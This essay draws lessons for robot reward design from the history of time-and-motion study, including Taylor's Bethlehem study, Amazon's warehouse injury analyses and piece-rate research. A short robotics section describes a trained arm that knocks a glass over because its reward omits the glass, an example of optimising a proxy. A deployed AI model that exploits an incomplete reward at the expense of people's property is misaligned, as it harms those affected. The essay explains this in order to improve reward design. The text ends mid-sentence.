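# Lessons from Time-and-Motion Study for Writing Robot Rewards

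## How does a time study work, and how is a robot's reward like one?

Time-and-motion study is a set of methods for measuring physical work and deciding how people should do it. An analyst watches a job, times its parts and works out how long the job ought to take. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed the timing methods in Pennsylvania steel mills from the 1880s, and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth developed the study of motions. Employers have used the results ever since to plan output, set pay and discipline people who fall behind.

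Engineers who train robots now write similar numbers. To train a robot arm to pack boxes, an engineer writes a score for packing instead of specifying every movement, and a training program alters the arm's behaviour until the score stops rising. Both trades share a problem because they replace a physical job with a number and then press for better results on it. The number always omits some of what the job involves, such as the packer's back, the contents of the box, or the person at the next table. How these fare under that pressure depends a good deal on how the number was set, and time study has a much longer record than robot training.

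### From stopwatch to standard time

A time study produces a standard time, the time an employer officially expects a job to take, including rest and delays. The analyst first settles the method and records the conditions, such as the tools in use and the weight of the piece. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1903) thought that beginners, including himself, mostly went wrong at this step. Several times, he and an assistant had to throw away months of observations because they had not recorded a detail that seemed trivial.

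Next the analyst splits the job into elements. Taylor's example was digging earth and moving it by wheelbarrow. The man fills the barrow, throws down the shovel and lifts the handles, wheels the load out, tips it and turns, comes back empty, then drops the barrow and starts to shovel again. Taylor divided the work this finely because whole jobs hardly ever repeat exactly, but their elements do. Wheeling a full barrow takes as long with sand as with clay, so an analyst who has timed the job with one material needs to time only the filling for the other. He reckoned that timing fifty or sixty small elements would be enough to work out the time for many thousands of shovelling jobs.

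The analyst then keeps a stopwatch running, notes the reading at each change of element and averages each element's time over many repetitions. The number of readings needed depends on how much the element varies and how often it occurs.

Up to this point the procedure is measurement. But the worker being timed may be faster or slower than normal, so the analyst rates the worker's pace, with 1.0 for normal and 1.1 for ten per cent faster. Multiplying the observed time by the rating gives the time a worker at normal pace would need. The analyst then adds a percentage, called an allowance, for rest, personal needs and delays.

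standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a worker takes 40 seconds on average to fit a part, and the analyst rates the pace at 1.1. A worker at normal pace would need 40 × 1.1 = 44 seconds. An allowance of 15 per cent brings this to 44 × 1.15 = 50.6 seconds, or about 71 parts an hour.

Only the 40 seconds was measured. The rating and the allowance are judgements, and they change the result a lot. A second analyst might watch the same worker, rate the pace at 1.0 and allow 10 per cent, which gives 44 seconds a part, or 82 parts an hour. A third might choose 1.2 and 20 per cent, which gives 57.6 seconds, or about 62 parts an hour. All three analysts read the watch correctly, but a worker whose pay depends on the figure would have to make about a third more parts under the second analyst's standard than under the third's to earn the same money.

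Taylor knew where the soft spots were. He admitted that the percentages for rest and delay looked like the hardest part to investigate, and he called the differences in men's speed perhaps the greatest difficulty of all. For rest, his answer was more measurement. In the wheelbarrow example he compared the net time per barrow, built up from the elements, with the gross time per barrow over the whole spell of work, and put rest and necessary delays at about 27 per cent. That is a real measurement, but it measures the rest those men took on that contract, which need not be the rest they needed. (An analyst also has to be clear about what the percentage is a percentage of. Rest that fills 27 per cent of the day comes to 37 per cent on top of the working time.)

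To account for pace, he preferred to time only "first-class men" working at their best, and then estimate how much slower an average man would be. He thought this estimate was simple to make.

### The pig iron at Bethlehem

Taylor's most famous study relied almost entirely on judgement. The Bethlehem steel company, which hired him in 1898, had 80,000 tons of pig iron to move from its yard into railway cars. A pig was a slab of iron weighing 92 pounds. On a good day a labourer loaded about 300 of them, 12 or 13 tons, and earned $1.15.

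On 13 March 1899 two of Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, picked ten men they thought particularly fast and told them to load as fast as they could. At that rate each man would have loaded more than 75 tons in a full day, according to Snow's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*. The trial lasted fourteen minutes, on one cool morning, with a single railway car to fill, according to *Henry Noll (1871-1925)*, ExplorePAHistory's short life of the labourer whom the study made famous. Loading 75 tons in a ten-hour day means loading one pig about every 20 seconds. Gillespie and Wolle saw that nobody would keep this up, so they cut the figure by 40 per cent for rest and delays, which left 45 tons, nearly four times the usual day's work.

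Snow asks why the cut was 40 per cent rather than 55 or 60, and ExplorePAHistory calls it arbitrary and unexplained. A 60 per cent cut would have set the day's work at 30 tons, the top of the range that most of the other labourers struggled to reach. In terms of the formula above, cutting output by 40 per cent is the same as adding 67 per cent to the time for each pig. That allowance is less generous than it looks, because the study had no pace rating. Gillespie and Wolle had chosen the men for speed and told them to go flat out, so a single guess had to cover both how much faster these ten were working than an ordinary loader and how much rest an ordinary loader would need.

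Taylor later published a rule that looked firmer. He wrote that a first-class man carrying 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for only 43 per cent of the day. With 46-pound half-pigs, the share rose to 58 per cent. Taylor had run three series of experiments on heavy labour without finding a rule, and then his colleague Carl Barth, a better mathematician, plotted the data and produced this one. The general idea that heavier loads need longer recovery is sensible, but Snow considers Taylor's attempts at a law of exhaustion about as dubious as the 40 per cent.

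On 16 March the assistants asked the loaders to move from day wages to piece-rate pay (pay per unit produced, here per ton). The loaders refused. The assistants came back the next day with orders to fire anyone who would not accept. Gillespie and Wolle then found seven other men, of whom five turned up on 30 March and three the day after. Only one of those, Henry Noll, was both able and willing to continue, and at times he was the only man in the piece-rate gang. One assistant wrote that most of the men who tried the new rate "break down after two or three days".

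Taylor's 1911 book *The Principles of Scientific Management* calls Noll "Schmidt" and portrays him as a slow-witted labourer who loads 47 tons a day for $1.85 because an expert tells him when to lift and when to sit down. According to ExplorePAHistory, the real figures were 45 tons and $1.70, and Noll could read and write, served in the volunteer fire department and was building his own house. Snow adds that Taylor's long dialogue with Schmidt is fiction. Both accounts are plainly hostile to Taylor, which may be a reason to discount them a little. But Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, worked almost entirely from primary sources and also concluded that the anecdote was erroneous. Some of the stories against Taylor were wrong too. In the 1910s his critics were sure that overwork had killed Noll, until an associate of Taylor's found him alive and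 driving a team of horses.

The remaining evidence shows only that one unusually strong man could load 45 tons a day and that most men could not. Taylor would not have seen this as a refutation, since he meant the rate for first-class men and expected others to leave. *Shop Management* warns owners that a certain percentage of workers, "with the best of intentions", will fail to reach the new speed and will have no place in the works. This makes the standard hard to check later, because once the men who cannot meet a rate have gone, the output of those who stay will make almost any rate look reasonable.

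### Studying the motion instead of the minute

The Gilbreths instead asked which movements a job needs at all. They filmed people at work with a record of the time in view, looked for motions to remove, and used the films to teach the better method. They also made chronocyclegraphs, photographs that trace the path of a moving hand with spots marking time, and built solid models of the paths. In *Applied Motion Study*, Gilbreth shows the time spots painted on such a model, each shaded from white to black so that it seems to point in the direction of travel.

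An analyst can shorten a job by trimming the rest allowance, which leaves the worker with less rest, or by removing a stoop or a reach, which may also make the work easier. The Gilbreths treated fatigue as waste to design out of the work, and in the subtitle of their book on fatigue they called its study a first step in motion study. They split with Taylor in 1914 over his attitude to workers.

Their work led to predetermined motion times. In the 1940s three American engineers, Harold Maynard, John Schwab and Gustave Stegemerten, filmed workers at the Westinghouse Brake and Signal Corporation at 16 frames a second. They divided the work into basic motions such as reach, grasp, move, position and release, and counted frames to time each one. They published their system, Methods-Time Measurement, in 1948. An analyst can use its tables to calculate the time for a job before anyone has done it,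 without using a stopwatch or rating anyone's pace.

The tables still depend on a judgement about pace, but engineers make it when they build the tables instead of during each new study. At Westinghouse, three engineers rated every sequence during filming, and the team discarded a sequence if the ratings did not closely agree. Agreement among raters makes the tables consistent, but it also builds one group's idea of a normal pace into every standard derived from them. The allowance for rest remains a separate choice.

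### The stopwatch in front of Congress

In 1911, the US Army brought Taylor's methods into its arsenal at Watertown, Massachusetts, and the foundry workers walked out. The trouble began when one of them refused to work against a stopwatch, Aitken writes in *Scientific Management in Action*. The men returned within days, but the dispute had reached Congress. A special committee took evidence from October 1911 to February 1912, and the transcripts fill the three volumes of the House of Representatives' *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*. Congress later banned time studies and premium pay in government service.

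Taylor appeared before the committee for four days. In *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*, Kanigel describes two complaints from organised labour. The first was that the system was a speed-up and that any extra pay would soon disappear. The second, more fundamental complaint was that people in a Taylor shop worked to somebody else's plan, minute by minute, and lost the part of the job that had called for thought. Taylor's own methods can't have helped workers trust him. He wrote that he did not believe in spying on workmen, but he recommended hiding up to three watches in a hollow notebook when an open study would only cause "a row".

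The economist Robert Hoxie investigated the matter in 1915 for the federal Commission on Industrial Relations, assisted by Robert Valentine, a specialist in employment management, and John Frey, a specialist in labour questions. Both men signed the report with him, according to the Japanese paper *「ホクシー報告書」と科学的管理* ("The Hoxie Report and Scientific Management"), which also quotes the commission's chairman as saying that the commission's final report had incorporated the investigators' findings. According to Snow, that final report found "no reasonable basis" for a range of claims about the system's respect for workers' health.

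Hoxie (1916), in *Why Organized Labor Opposes Scientific Management*, argued that unions and scientific management conflicted in principle. He saw time and motion study as the distinctive device of scientific management, and he thought it served a system of constant change. A craft union protects its members through fixed and uniform terms. If management can restudy a job whenever the method changes, no agreed rate is safe for long. On this view, more accurate timing would not have resolved the conflict.

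Parts of Taylor's reply were good. His formulas included rest as a percentage that the analyst had to find, and *Shop Management* promises workers a permanent raise of 30 to 100 per cent. Since 1895 he had urged employers not to cut the rate once the men had sped up. He answered critics who named shops that had seen strikes by saying that those shops had not adopted the whole system. When the committee's chairman asked whether employers in search of profit would really follow the golden rule of their own accord, Taylor said, "If they had any sense, they would." Copley (1923) prints the exchange at the front of *Frederick W. Taylor*.

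On paper the method included rest and fair rates, but it gave workers no way to insist on either. In 1914 the commission's lawyer, William Thompson, questioned Taylor about this, and Taylor conceded that the owner chose the system and that the workers had no say in choosing the investigator. He would not concede that the investigator decided anything. He told Thompson that the decisions came from a "code of laws" that nobody had framed. That is hard to reconcile with what happened at Bethlehem, where two of his assistants chose the figure of 40 per cent.

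### A robot's reward

A robot that learns its work chooses its actions using a learned rule called a policy. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next motor command. In most current systems, it is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable values, which are set by training because there are far too many for a person to set by hand.

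In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The score is called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, the procedure optimizes only for the total reward.

Designers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of terms. For an arm that puts cups on a shelf, a simple version might be:

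reward = 10 × (1 if the cup is on the shelf, otherwise 0) + 2 × (metres moved towards the shelf) − 0.01 × (motor effort)

The first term stands for the job. The second gives partial credit, since early attempts nearly all fail and a training program learns little from a long run of zeros. The third discourages violent movement. A sensor or a simulator can supply the quantities in the brackets, but the designer picks the 10, the 2 and the 0.01 and adjusts them after watching what the robot does. Like the pace rating and the allowance in a time study, these numbers are set by judgment rather than measured.

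If a wine glass stands between the arm and the shelf, half a metre away, going round the glass takes, say, 120 units of effort and earns 10 + 1 − 1.2 = 9.8. Going straight through takes 80 units and earns 10 + 1 − 0.8 = 10.2. (The arm ends up half a metre nearer either way.) Training will favour the straight path, and the arm will knock the glass to the floor. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer uses in place of what he or she wants, presumably a tidy kitchen. The broken glass is a side effect, a consequence of doing the task that the measure does not count. Leaving the glass out of the sum gave it a weight of zero, even though the designer didn't decide that glasses are worthless.

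A robot can also learn by imitation, which needs no reward. A person steers the arm through the task, often by remote control and often hundreds of times, and training adjusts the policy to predict what the person would do next. Training also captures some of the demonstrator's care without anyone having to specify it. If people steer round the glass, the policy will mostly go round it too. But the policy will also copy their hesitations and mistakes, and it can drift into situations that no demonstration covered, so many teams begin with imitation and then improve the policy with a reward. Even teams that use imitation alone usually choose the final policy by a number, comparing several versions and keeping the one with the highest success rate.

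Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so engineers do much of it in simulation, where a physics program runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. They vary the friction, weights and lighting in the hope that the policy will cope with a real kitchen. But a simulator contains only what people put into it. If the simulated glasses cannot break, a penalty for breaking them has no effect, even if the designer remembers to include one. Taylor's advice about writing down every condition of the job applies here almost unchanged.

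Designing a reward closely resembles a time study in that the designer breaks the job into parts, measures some of them, settles the rest by judgement, and combines them into a single figure in which the measured and judged parts are hard to tell apart. But a worker can meet a standard time and then stop, while training keeps adjusting the robot's behaviour to increase reward as long as more is available. In this respect, a reward is more like piece-rate pay, where every extra ton earns extra money.

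The clearest difference is that the robot has no stake in the rate. It draws no wage, does not need the rest that an allowance provides, and has no reason to fear that good work today will bring a harder target tomorrow. Human workers do have these concerns, and have long held back output because of them. Much of the resentment and bargaining in the labour history therefore has no counterpart in the robot. Its motors can wear out, and people and objects nearby can come to harm, but the robot will not object. The loaders at Bethlehem refused the new terms as soon as Gillespie and Wolle proposed them, but an arm with the reward above will go through the glass on every attempt, and its designer will find out only by checking something other than the score.

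## Did pressure for speed injure workers?

In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that workmen on generous piece-rate pay tended to overwork and ruin their health within a few years. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because a study has to separate the effect of the pay from the effects of the job and the worker. Employers use piece-rate pay mostly in physical jobs, which injure more people under any pay system, and the people who take those jobs may be unusually strong or careless.

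### Injuries under piece-rate pay

Each early study covered one trade. Swedish loggers had more accidents on piece rates than on hourly wages, according to research that Bender, Green and Heywood (2010) review in *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*. In Canada, researchers recorded tree cutters' heart rates and found that the cutters worked much harder on the easy plots, where they earned money fastest.

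Bender and colleagues then used a European survey of working conditions, which covered about 34,000 private-sector employees in 2000 and 2005. Among those on piece rates, 14.4 per cent reported a work injury, compared with 7.5 per cent of the rest. Adjusting for age, sex, country and year reduced the gap to about 5 percentage points, still large given that 8.4 per cent of the whole sample reported an injury. The gap was nearly 7 points for manual workers and 1.4 for everyone else. Workers who shared in profits reported no extra injuries.

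Differences in reported speed and hours explained only part of the injury gap between workers on piece-rate pay and other workers. Piece-rate workers reported working faster and longer, and fast work was associated with more injuries. But when Bender and colleagues compared manual workers who reported the same speed and hours, the gap only fell to 5.5 points. It was 5.7 points when they also accounted for repetitive tasks, heavy loads, noise and other hazards. The survey questions may have measured speed badly. Or piece-rate pay may also discourage whatever earns nothing, such as taking a break, maintaining a machine or having a minor injury treated early. In that case, a rule against hurrying would prevent only some of the harm.

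The survey sampled different people each year, so it could not show what happened to a worker whose pay changed. People who don't mind risk may choose piece-rate pay, which would exaggerate its effect on injuries, but people who rarely get hurt may also choose it, which would hide the effect. The survey also missed anyone too badly injured to be working. Bender and colleagues tried to correct for the choice of job by using precise quality standards to predict which jobs paid piece rates, and piece rates were still linked to injury. But firms often adopt such standards because piece-rate pay tempts people to skimp. The standards may therefore be a result of the pay, which makes the correction weak.

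Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, had better data for this problem because their American survey followed the same workers over time. They compared each worker's injuries with and without piece-rate pay or bonuses, so lasting traits such as carelessness cancelled out. They then made the comparison within a single job with a single employer, which also removed differences between safe and dangerous firms. Manual workers' risk of injury still rose substantially when they moved to this kind of pay. This is stronger evidence that the pay itself causes injuries, although it was not an experiment. For example, an employer might introduce a bonus just as orders pick up, and the rush could injure people with or without the bonus.

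British data support the same conclusion, though less directly. DeVaro and Pencavel (2019), in *Working Hours, Health and Absenteeism, and Performance Pay*, describe earlier research on 989 workplaces surveyed in both 2004 and 2011. Performance pay was associated with higher productivity, but also with more absence and more bone, joint and muscle problems. DeVaro and Pencavel asked whether very long hours explained the harm. Where more of a workplace's staff received performance pay, more of them worked at least 35 to 39 hours a week, but this pattern did not hold for 40 hours or more. Exhausting overtime therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the harm.

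### Amazon's Project Soteria

An employer can also press for speed through discipline. At Amazon's warehouses, software ranks workers in jobs such as picking (taking items from storage to fill orders) and sends automatic write-ups to the slowest 5 per cent. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

Much of what outsiders know about the effects comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which handles labour. The committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, had already accused Amazon of "unacceptable corporate greed" in the letter that opened the inquiry, so the company's internal papers are stronger evidence than the staff's commentary on them.

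The most important of these papers come from Project Soteria, which Amazon began in 2020 to explain an unexpected fall in warehouse injuries. From mid-March of that year, total injuries fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level. Amazon's analysts used 28 weeks of records on about 423,000 employees to examine 42 variables, including the weight people lifted, customer demand, write-ups and earlier injuries.

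That March, Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, paused the automatic write-ups and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Soteria's analysts concluded that pausing the write-ups and allowing the time off had both reduced injuries. They used a model to estimate that starting these two policies a week earlier would have cut the probability of injury by 42 per cent. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness, which the analysts attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower likelihood of a reported injury.

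But March 2020 is a bad month for such a study. A pandemic was under way, and within weeks Amazon also spread its workers out, hired more of them, raised their pay and sent first-aid staff to their workstations. The analysts judged the pause and the unlimited time off by comparing the weeks before with the weeks after. They adjusted for many other variables, but in a comparison of that kind it is easy to mistake the effect of one policy for that of another.

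Fear of catching COVID-19 could also have kept injured people away from doctors. Soteria's analysts tested this in a paper reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*. They looked at workers who insisted on seeing an outside doctor on the day they reported a non-urgent injury, and expected fear to reduce the share of muscle and joint complaints among them. The share averaged 56 per cent in 2019 and 58 per cent in 2020. But this test could not detect a general fall in visits, because the share would have stayed the same if fear had kept away half the people with sore backs and half of everyone else. Elsewhere in the paper, the analysts wrote that workers had "potentially" avoided treatment, and asked to survey the workers.

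The write-up result has a similar weakness, since a worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury. The analysts also found that the last two and a half hours of a shift contained 16.5 per cent of the injuries with a recorded time, less than the 20.8 per cent they would have expected from an even spread around the clock. This counts against a simple explanation based on fatigue, although a back strain can develop over weeks, and more than a quarter of the records had no recorded time.

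### How fast could a picker safely work?

Soteria's team recommended keeping the pause on write-ups and testing more generous time off. Amazon's leaders turned both down and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity or making more deliveries late. (They did narrow the write-ups to the slowest 3 per cent in October 2020, but later went back to 5 per cent.) The analysts then used a program to search for the highest output that kept predicted injuries under a set limit. For pickers in robotic warehouses, its "optimized" rate was 341 units an hour, compared with the rate of 282 at the time.

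The program reached 341 by changing several other things as well as the rate, so the figure alone does not show that people could work a fifth faster without getting hurt more often. Amazon would have had to raise staffing by 26 per cent, to full headcount, and increase unpaid time off by more than 600 per cent. It would also have had to issue far more write-ups, which is hard to reconcile with the team's own finding that write-ups were associated with a doubled risk. The analysts also noted that injuries generally rose with the rate. The Senate HELP Committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

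Project Elderwand, an internal study from about 2021, used the load on a picker's lower back to set an upper limit of 1,940 picking movements in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift and could exceed 3,000 at some sites. Soteria's 341 an hour would come to 3,069 a shift, about 58 percent above the Elderwand limit. The Soteria team was asking how to hold injuries at their current level, which was high, while the Elderwand team was asking how much repetition a back can take.

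Elderwand's analysts estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, meaning injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints, by 19.1 per cent. Picks would fall by exactly the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the analysts seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. They also estimated that every extra 100 items raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by only 3 or 4 per cent. The case for a limit may still be good, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the precise figure of 19.1 per cent implies.

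In a small trial of job rotation from April to June 2021, Soteria's team moved pickers at a Washington state warehouse to other work for at least a quarter of each shift, and the pickers' musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300. One site over three months is limited evidence, but the trial deliberately changed people's work, unlike the pandemic comparison.

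### Amazon's reply

Amazon called the Senate report selective, outdated and factually wrong. It said that it never used the Soteria paper, and that its own expert economists had found the method flawed. It argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries should have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28 per cent, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. Amazon attributed the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps, not to "pushing people harder".

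That is a reasonable explanation of delivery times, but it weakens the argument. If parcels arrive sooner because a warehouse is nearer the customer, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast people inside the warehouse are working. Injuries can then fall while deliveries speed up, even if picking faster does injure people.

Amazon also said that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site actually achieves, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown is doable. As at Bethlehem, this measure includes only the workers who have stayed, and it cannot show how two years at that pace will affect a worker's back.

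The company's best evidence is a 2022 reanalysis of Soteria's data by its Core AI team, which found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those averaging 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, and called this "frailty". The team admitted that it could not follow individuals over time, so some workers may have been slow because they were already hurt. It also had no data on the rates managers had asked for.

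Core AI then tried to get round the problem by using days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet, which changed everyone's pace for reasons unrelated to any one worker's health. These swings produced no statistically significant change in recordable injuries. That counts in Amazon's favour, but the uncertainty was wide. According to tables published by the Senate HELP Committee, slowing by 10 units an hour could have done anything from preventing 0.31 injuries a year per 100 full-time pickers to adding 0.58. Elderwand's limit would have slowed the average picker by about 50 units. If the effect simply scales up, the range becomes 1.6 fewer injuries to 2.9 more. For comparison, Sanders put Amazon's serious injuries at 6.6 per 100 workers in 2022. The method also looks only at injuries on the same day, so it would miss a tendon that gives out after months of picking.

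Elderwand was intended to use software to stop sending work to anyone who was going too fast and make them rest. Amazon said a pilot had shown the intervention to be ineffective, but an Amazon witness testified that, for technical reasons, the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot was also too small to measure musculoskeletal disorders. It therefore showed that the tool had failed, but not whether fewer movements would have protected workers' backs.

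Amazon also pointed to a Washington judge who dismissed the state's citations against it after six weeks of testimony. The judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The uncertainty of the internal studies may help explain why the state failed to prove its case, but the ruling does not show that the pace was safe.

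### Birds per minute and birds per worker

A 2025 study for the US Department of Agriculture covered 1,047 workers at 11 American chicken plants with line speeds of 140 to 175 birds a minute, measured on the evisceration line. It classified 81 per cent of the workers as at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders. The risk was linked to handling rate, the number of units one worker handles each minute, but not to line speed.

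Staffing explains how both results can be true. Suppose two plants each have four people sharing a task on a line running at 140 birds a minute, so each person handles 35. Both plants speed the line up to 175. If the first adds a fifth person, each still handles 35. If the second adds nobody, each handles almost 44. A researcher who records only line speed will group the two plants together and may well find no link between speed and injury, although workers at the second plant have a quarter more to do.

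The industry is right that a faster line need not hurt anyone, but it is harmless to workers only if the plant adds enough people or machines to keep the handling rate down. A limit on line speed does not require the plant to add any, and the existing limit was not protecting workers very well if four in five were at high risk. The National Chicken Council (2026) told regulators that the federal government had studied line speeds thoroughly. It cited a pilot programme, begun in 1997, that let 20 chicken plants run at up to 175 birds a minute, and an early evaluation that found less contamination on the carcasses, which is a measure of food safety rather than of harm to workers.

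In February 2026 the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) proposed raising the limit for chickens from 140 birds a minute to 175, and for turkeys from 55 to 60. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) opposed the change, as did a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026), writing in a personal capacity. When the comment period closed in April, the higher limits were still a proposal.

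The proposal would also define maximum line speed by the time an inspector needs to examine a carcass, according to NCC Washington Report's *FSIS Line Speed Proposed Rule Publishes in Federal Register* (2026). Plants would no longer have to submit annual statements about their worker-safety programmes, a requirement FSIS considers outside its legal authority. Inspectors could still order a plant to slow down when they could not examine every bird properly (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, 2026). Birds per minute is a sensible unit for that purpose because it measures the inspector's workload, but the agency could enforce its limit perfectly without detecting injuries to the wrists of a worker cutting wings further along the line, whose workload it does not measure.

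FSIS has proposed removing the cap of 1,106 pigs an hour for pork plants under its new inspection system. It first removed the cap in 2019, according to its *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), but a federal court restored it in 2021 because the agency had not properly considered worker safety.

### What warehouse robots did to injuries

The way a company counts injuries can hide harm too. Many safety measures cover only injuries that keep people off work, and by that measure Amazon's warehouse robots look like a success, even though less serious injuries are more common where they are used. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at robotic and traditional warehouses. With robots, severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls that cause people to miss work, were 40 per cent lower, but non-severe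 injuries were 77 per cent higher. The non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put people on lighter duties without sending them home.

The total number of injuries rises whenever non-severe injuries start out more than about half as common as severe ones. In a traditional warehouse with four severe injuries and four non-severe ones, for example, these percentages would change the counts to about 2.4 and 7.1, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. Many people would still accept more strained wrists in exchange for fewer broken legs, but they can weigh that trade only if somebody counts both. Amazon's own figures fit the pattern, since injuries that made people miss a day of work fell much faster than recordable injuries as a whole. But a company can also lower the missed-work figure by giving injured people light duties.

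Amazon did not choose its robotic sites at random, so other differences between the buildings may explain part of the result. But Burtch and colleagues attribute at least some of the extra non-severe injuries to the faster pace. The timing supports this, because the increase was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two or three times as fast as at a traditional site.

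The robots caused this by removing the walking. In a traditional warehouse, a picker might walk ten miles a day between shelves. That is tiring, and people trip, but it rests the back and arms between reaches. In a robotic warehouse, robots bring the shelves to the picker, often one straight after another, and the picker only has to reach, grasp and scan. At Elderwand's recorded average, a worker picks an item every 13.5 seconds. Half that rate would leave 27 seconds between picks. Walking had served as a rest allowance that nobody had written into the standard time, and when the robots took it over, Amazon filled the time with more picks.

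In 2022 Soteria's team proposed a trial that would give some of that time back by leaving 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves arrived. Core AI advised against the trial, and Amazon dropped it. In Core AI's tables, which the Senate HELP Committee published, longer gaps went with fewer recordable injuries among pickers but more injuries among the workers who load the shelves. Only a trial could have shown whether the gaps caused these differences.

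## Did pay for quantity lower quality?

A packer in a hurry can save time in ways that harm the parcel as well as her own back. Economists have a standard model of this, in which a job has several parts and the employer pays for only one, but it is hard to test in a real workplace. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*. A researcher needs good records of quality to see whether it fell, but if such records exist, the employer can probably also use them to dock pay for bad work, which removes the incentive to sacrifice quality for speed.

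### Secret inspectors in Fujian

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got round this by hiring inspectors the workers did not know about. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions at five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed clocks, alarms and GPS accessories, or assembled small clock parts. The factories counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5 per cent of it, and kept no record of who had made the pieces they checked. The secret inspectors checked every piece, in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and noted whose it was.

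A session usually lasted three days. On the first day, the researchers only took measurements. On the second, half the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for that day, and the other half got a letter thanking them for their hard work. On the third day, the two groups swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker's work with and without the bonus offer. Workers faced no penalty for defects. At one clock factory, where workers averaged about 600 pieces an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each piece above 700. In another session, the average bonus was about 40 per cent of a day's pay, and the largest was almost double a day's pay.

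Compared with the thank-you letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. (The defect rate is the number of faults divided by the number a worker could have made, since one piece can have several.)

The bonus very probably increased defects, but "by a third" is a safer description than "by 72 per cent". Hong and colleagues got the larger figure by working with logarithms of defect rates. Zero has no logarithm, and workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the recorded hours, so they added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no faults to one in a thousand counts as a ten-thousandfold increase, so a few such hours can move the average a lot. The plain averages rose from 1.23 per cent of possible faults to 1.63 per cent, or by about a third, and that difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong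 and colleagues report that their main results hold up when they add a different small number or don't use logarithms.

### Why only some workers' quality fell

Nearly all of the change came from the three factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised output there by 29.0 per cent and defects by 97.0 per cent. In the plain averages, defects rose from 2.37 to 3.16 per cent of possible faults. In the two factories that already used piece-rate pay, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the change in defects was not statistically significant. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), reports the same split.

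Hong and colleagues explain this by arguing that going a little faster is easy for someone working at a comfortable pace and hard for someone who is already rushing. Workers on piece rates had probably been close to their limit before the experiment began, so the bonus got little more speed out of them and gave them little reason to work less carefully. The hourly workers had plenty of room to speed up. Hong and colleagues call this interpretation speculative.

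If they are right, the result for the piece-rate workers is little evidence on whether piece rates are harmless, because any harm to quality would have happened when the factory first adopted them and would already be included in the first day's measurements. On that day, the piece-rate workers made about 0.13 per cent of the possible faults, against 1.9 per cent for the hourly workers. But the two groups did different tasks. The piece-rate workers wedged parts into clock modules or twined metal threads, while the hourly workers mostly packed and finished products, and wedging a part may be harder to get wrong.

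The thank-you letter raised the hourly workers' output to 21 per cent above its first-day level, and when Hong and colleagues compared each worker with her own earlier record, they found no increase in defects. People on a flat wage could evidently work much faster without getting sloppy. The bonus raised output much further, to 50 per cent above the first day, so the extra defects may have come from the speed itself or from workers choosing to take less care, and the experiment cannot show which.

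Output rose even after subtracting the defects. If we assume for simplicity that each piece can have only one fault, the hourly workers went from averaging about 87 good pieces and 2 bad ones an hour to 113 good and nearly 4 bad. Before counting the cost of the bonus, a factory owner gains unless a bad piece costs more than about 16 times what a good one brings in. A badly packed wall clock is unlikely to cost that much. An alarm that fails to go off easily could, but most of that cost would fall on the buyer.

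### Charging for mistakes

An employer can also put a price on errors. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, hired 60 students in Shenzhen to type in answers from questionnaires. Another firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires, so a computer could count every mistake. The researchers randomly assigned the students to a morning shift, where a manager checked half of them each day, or an afternoon shift, where the manager checked a tenth.

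For the first seven working days everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and a checked student with too many mistakes got a reprimand. After that the pay was 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, with a fine for any student whom the manager checked:

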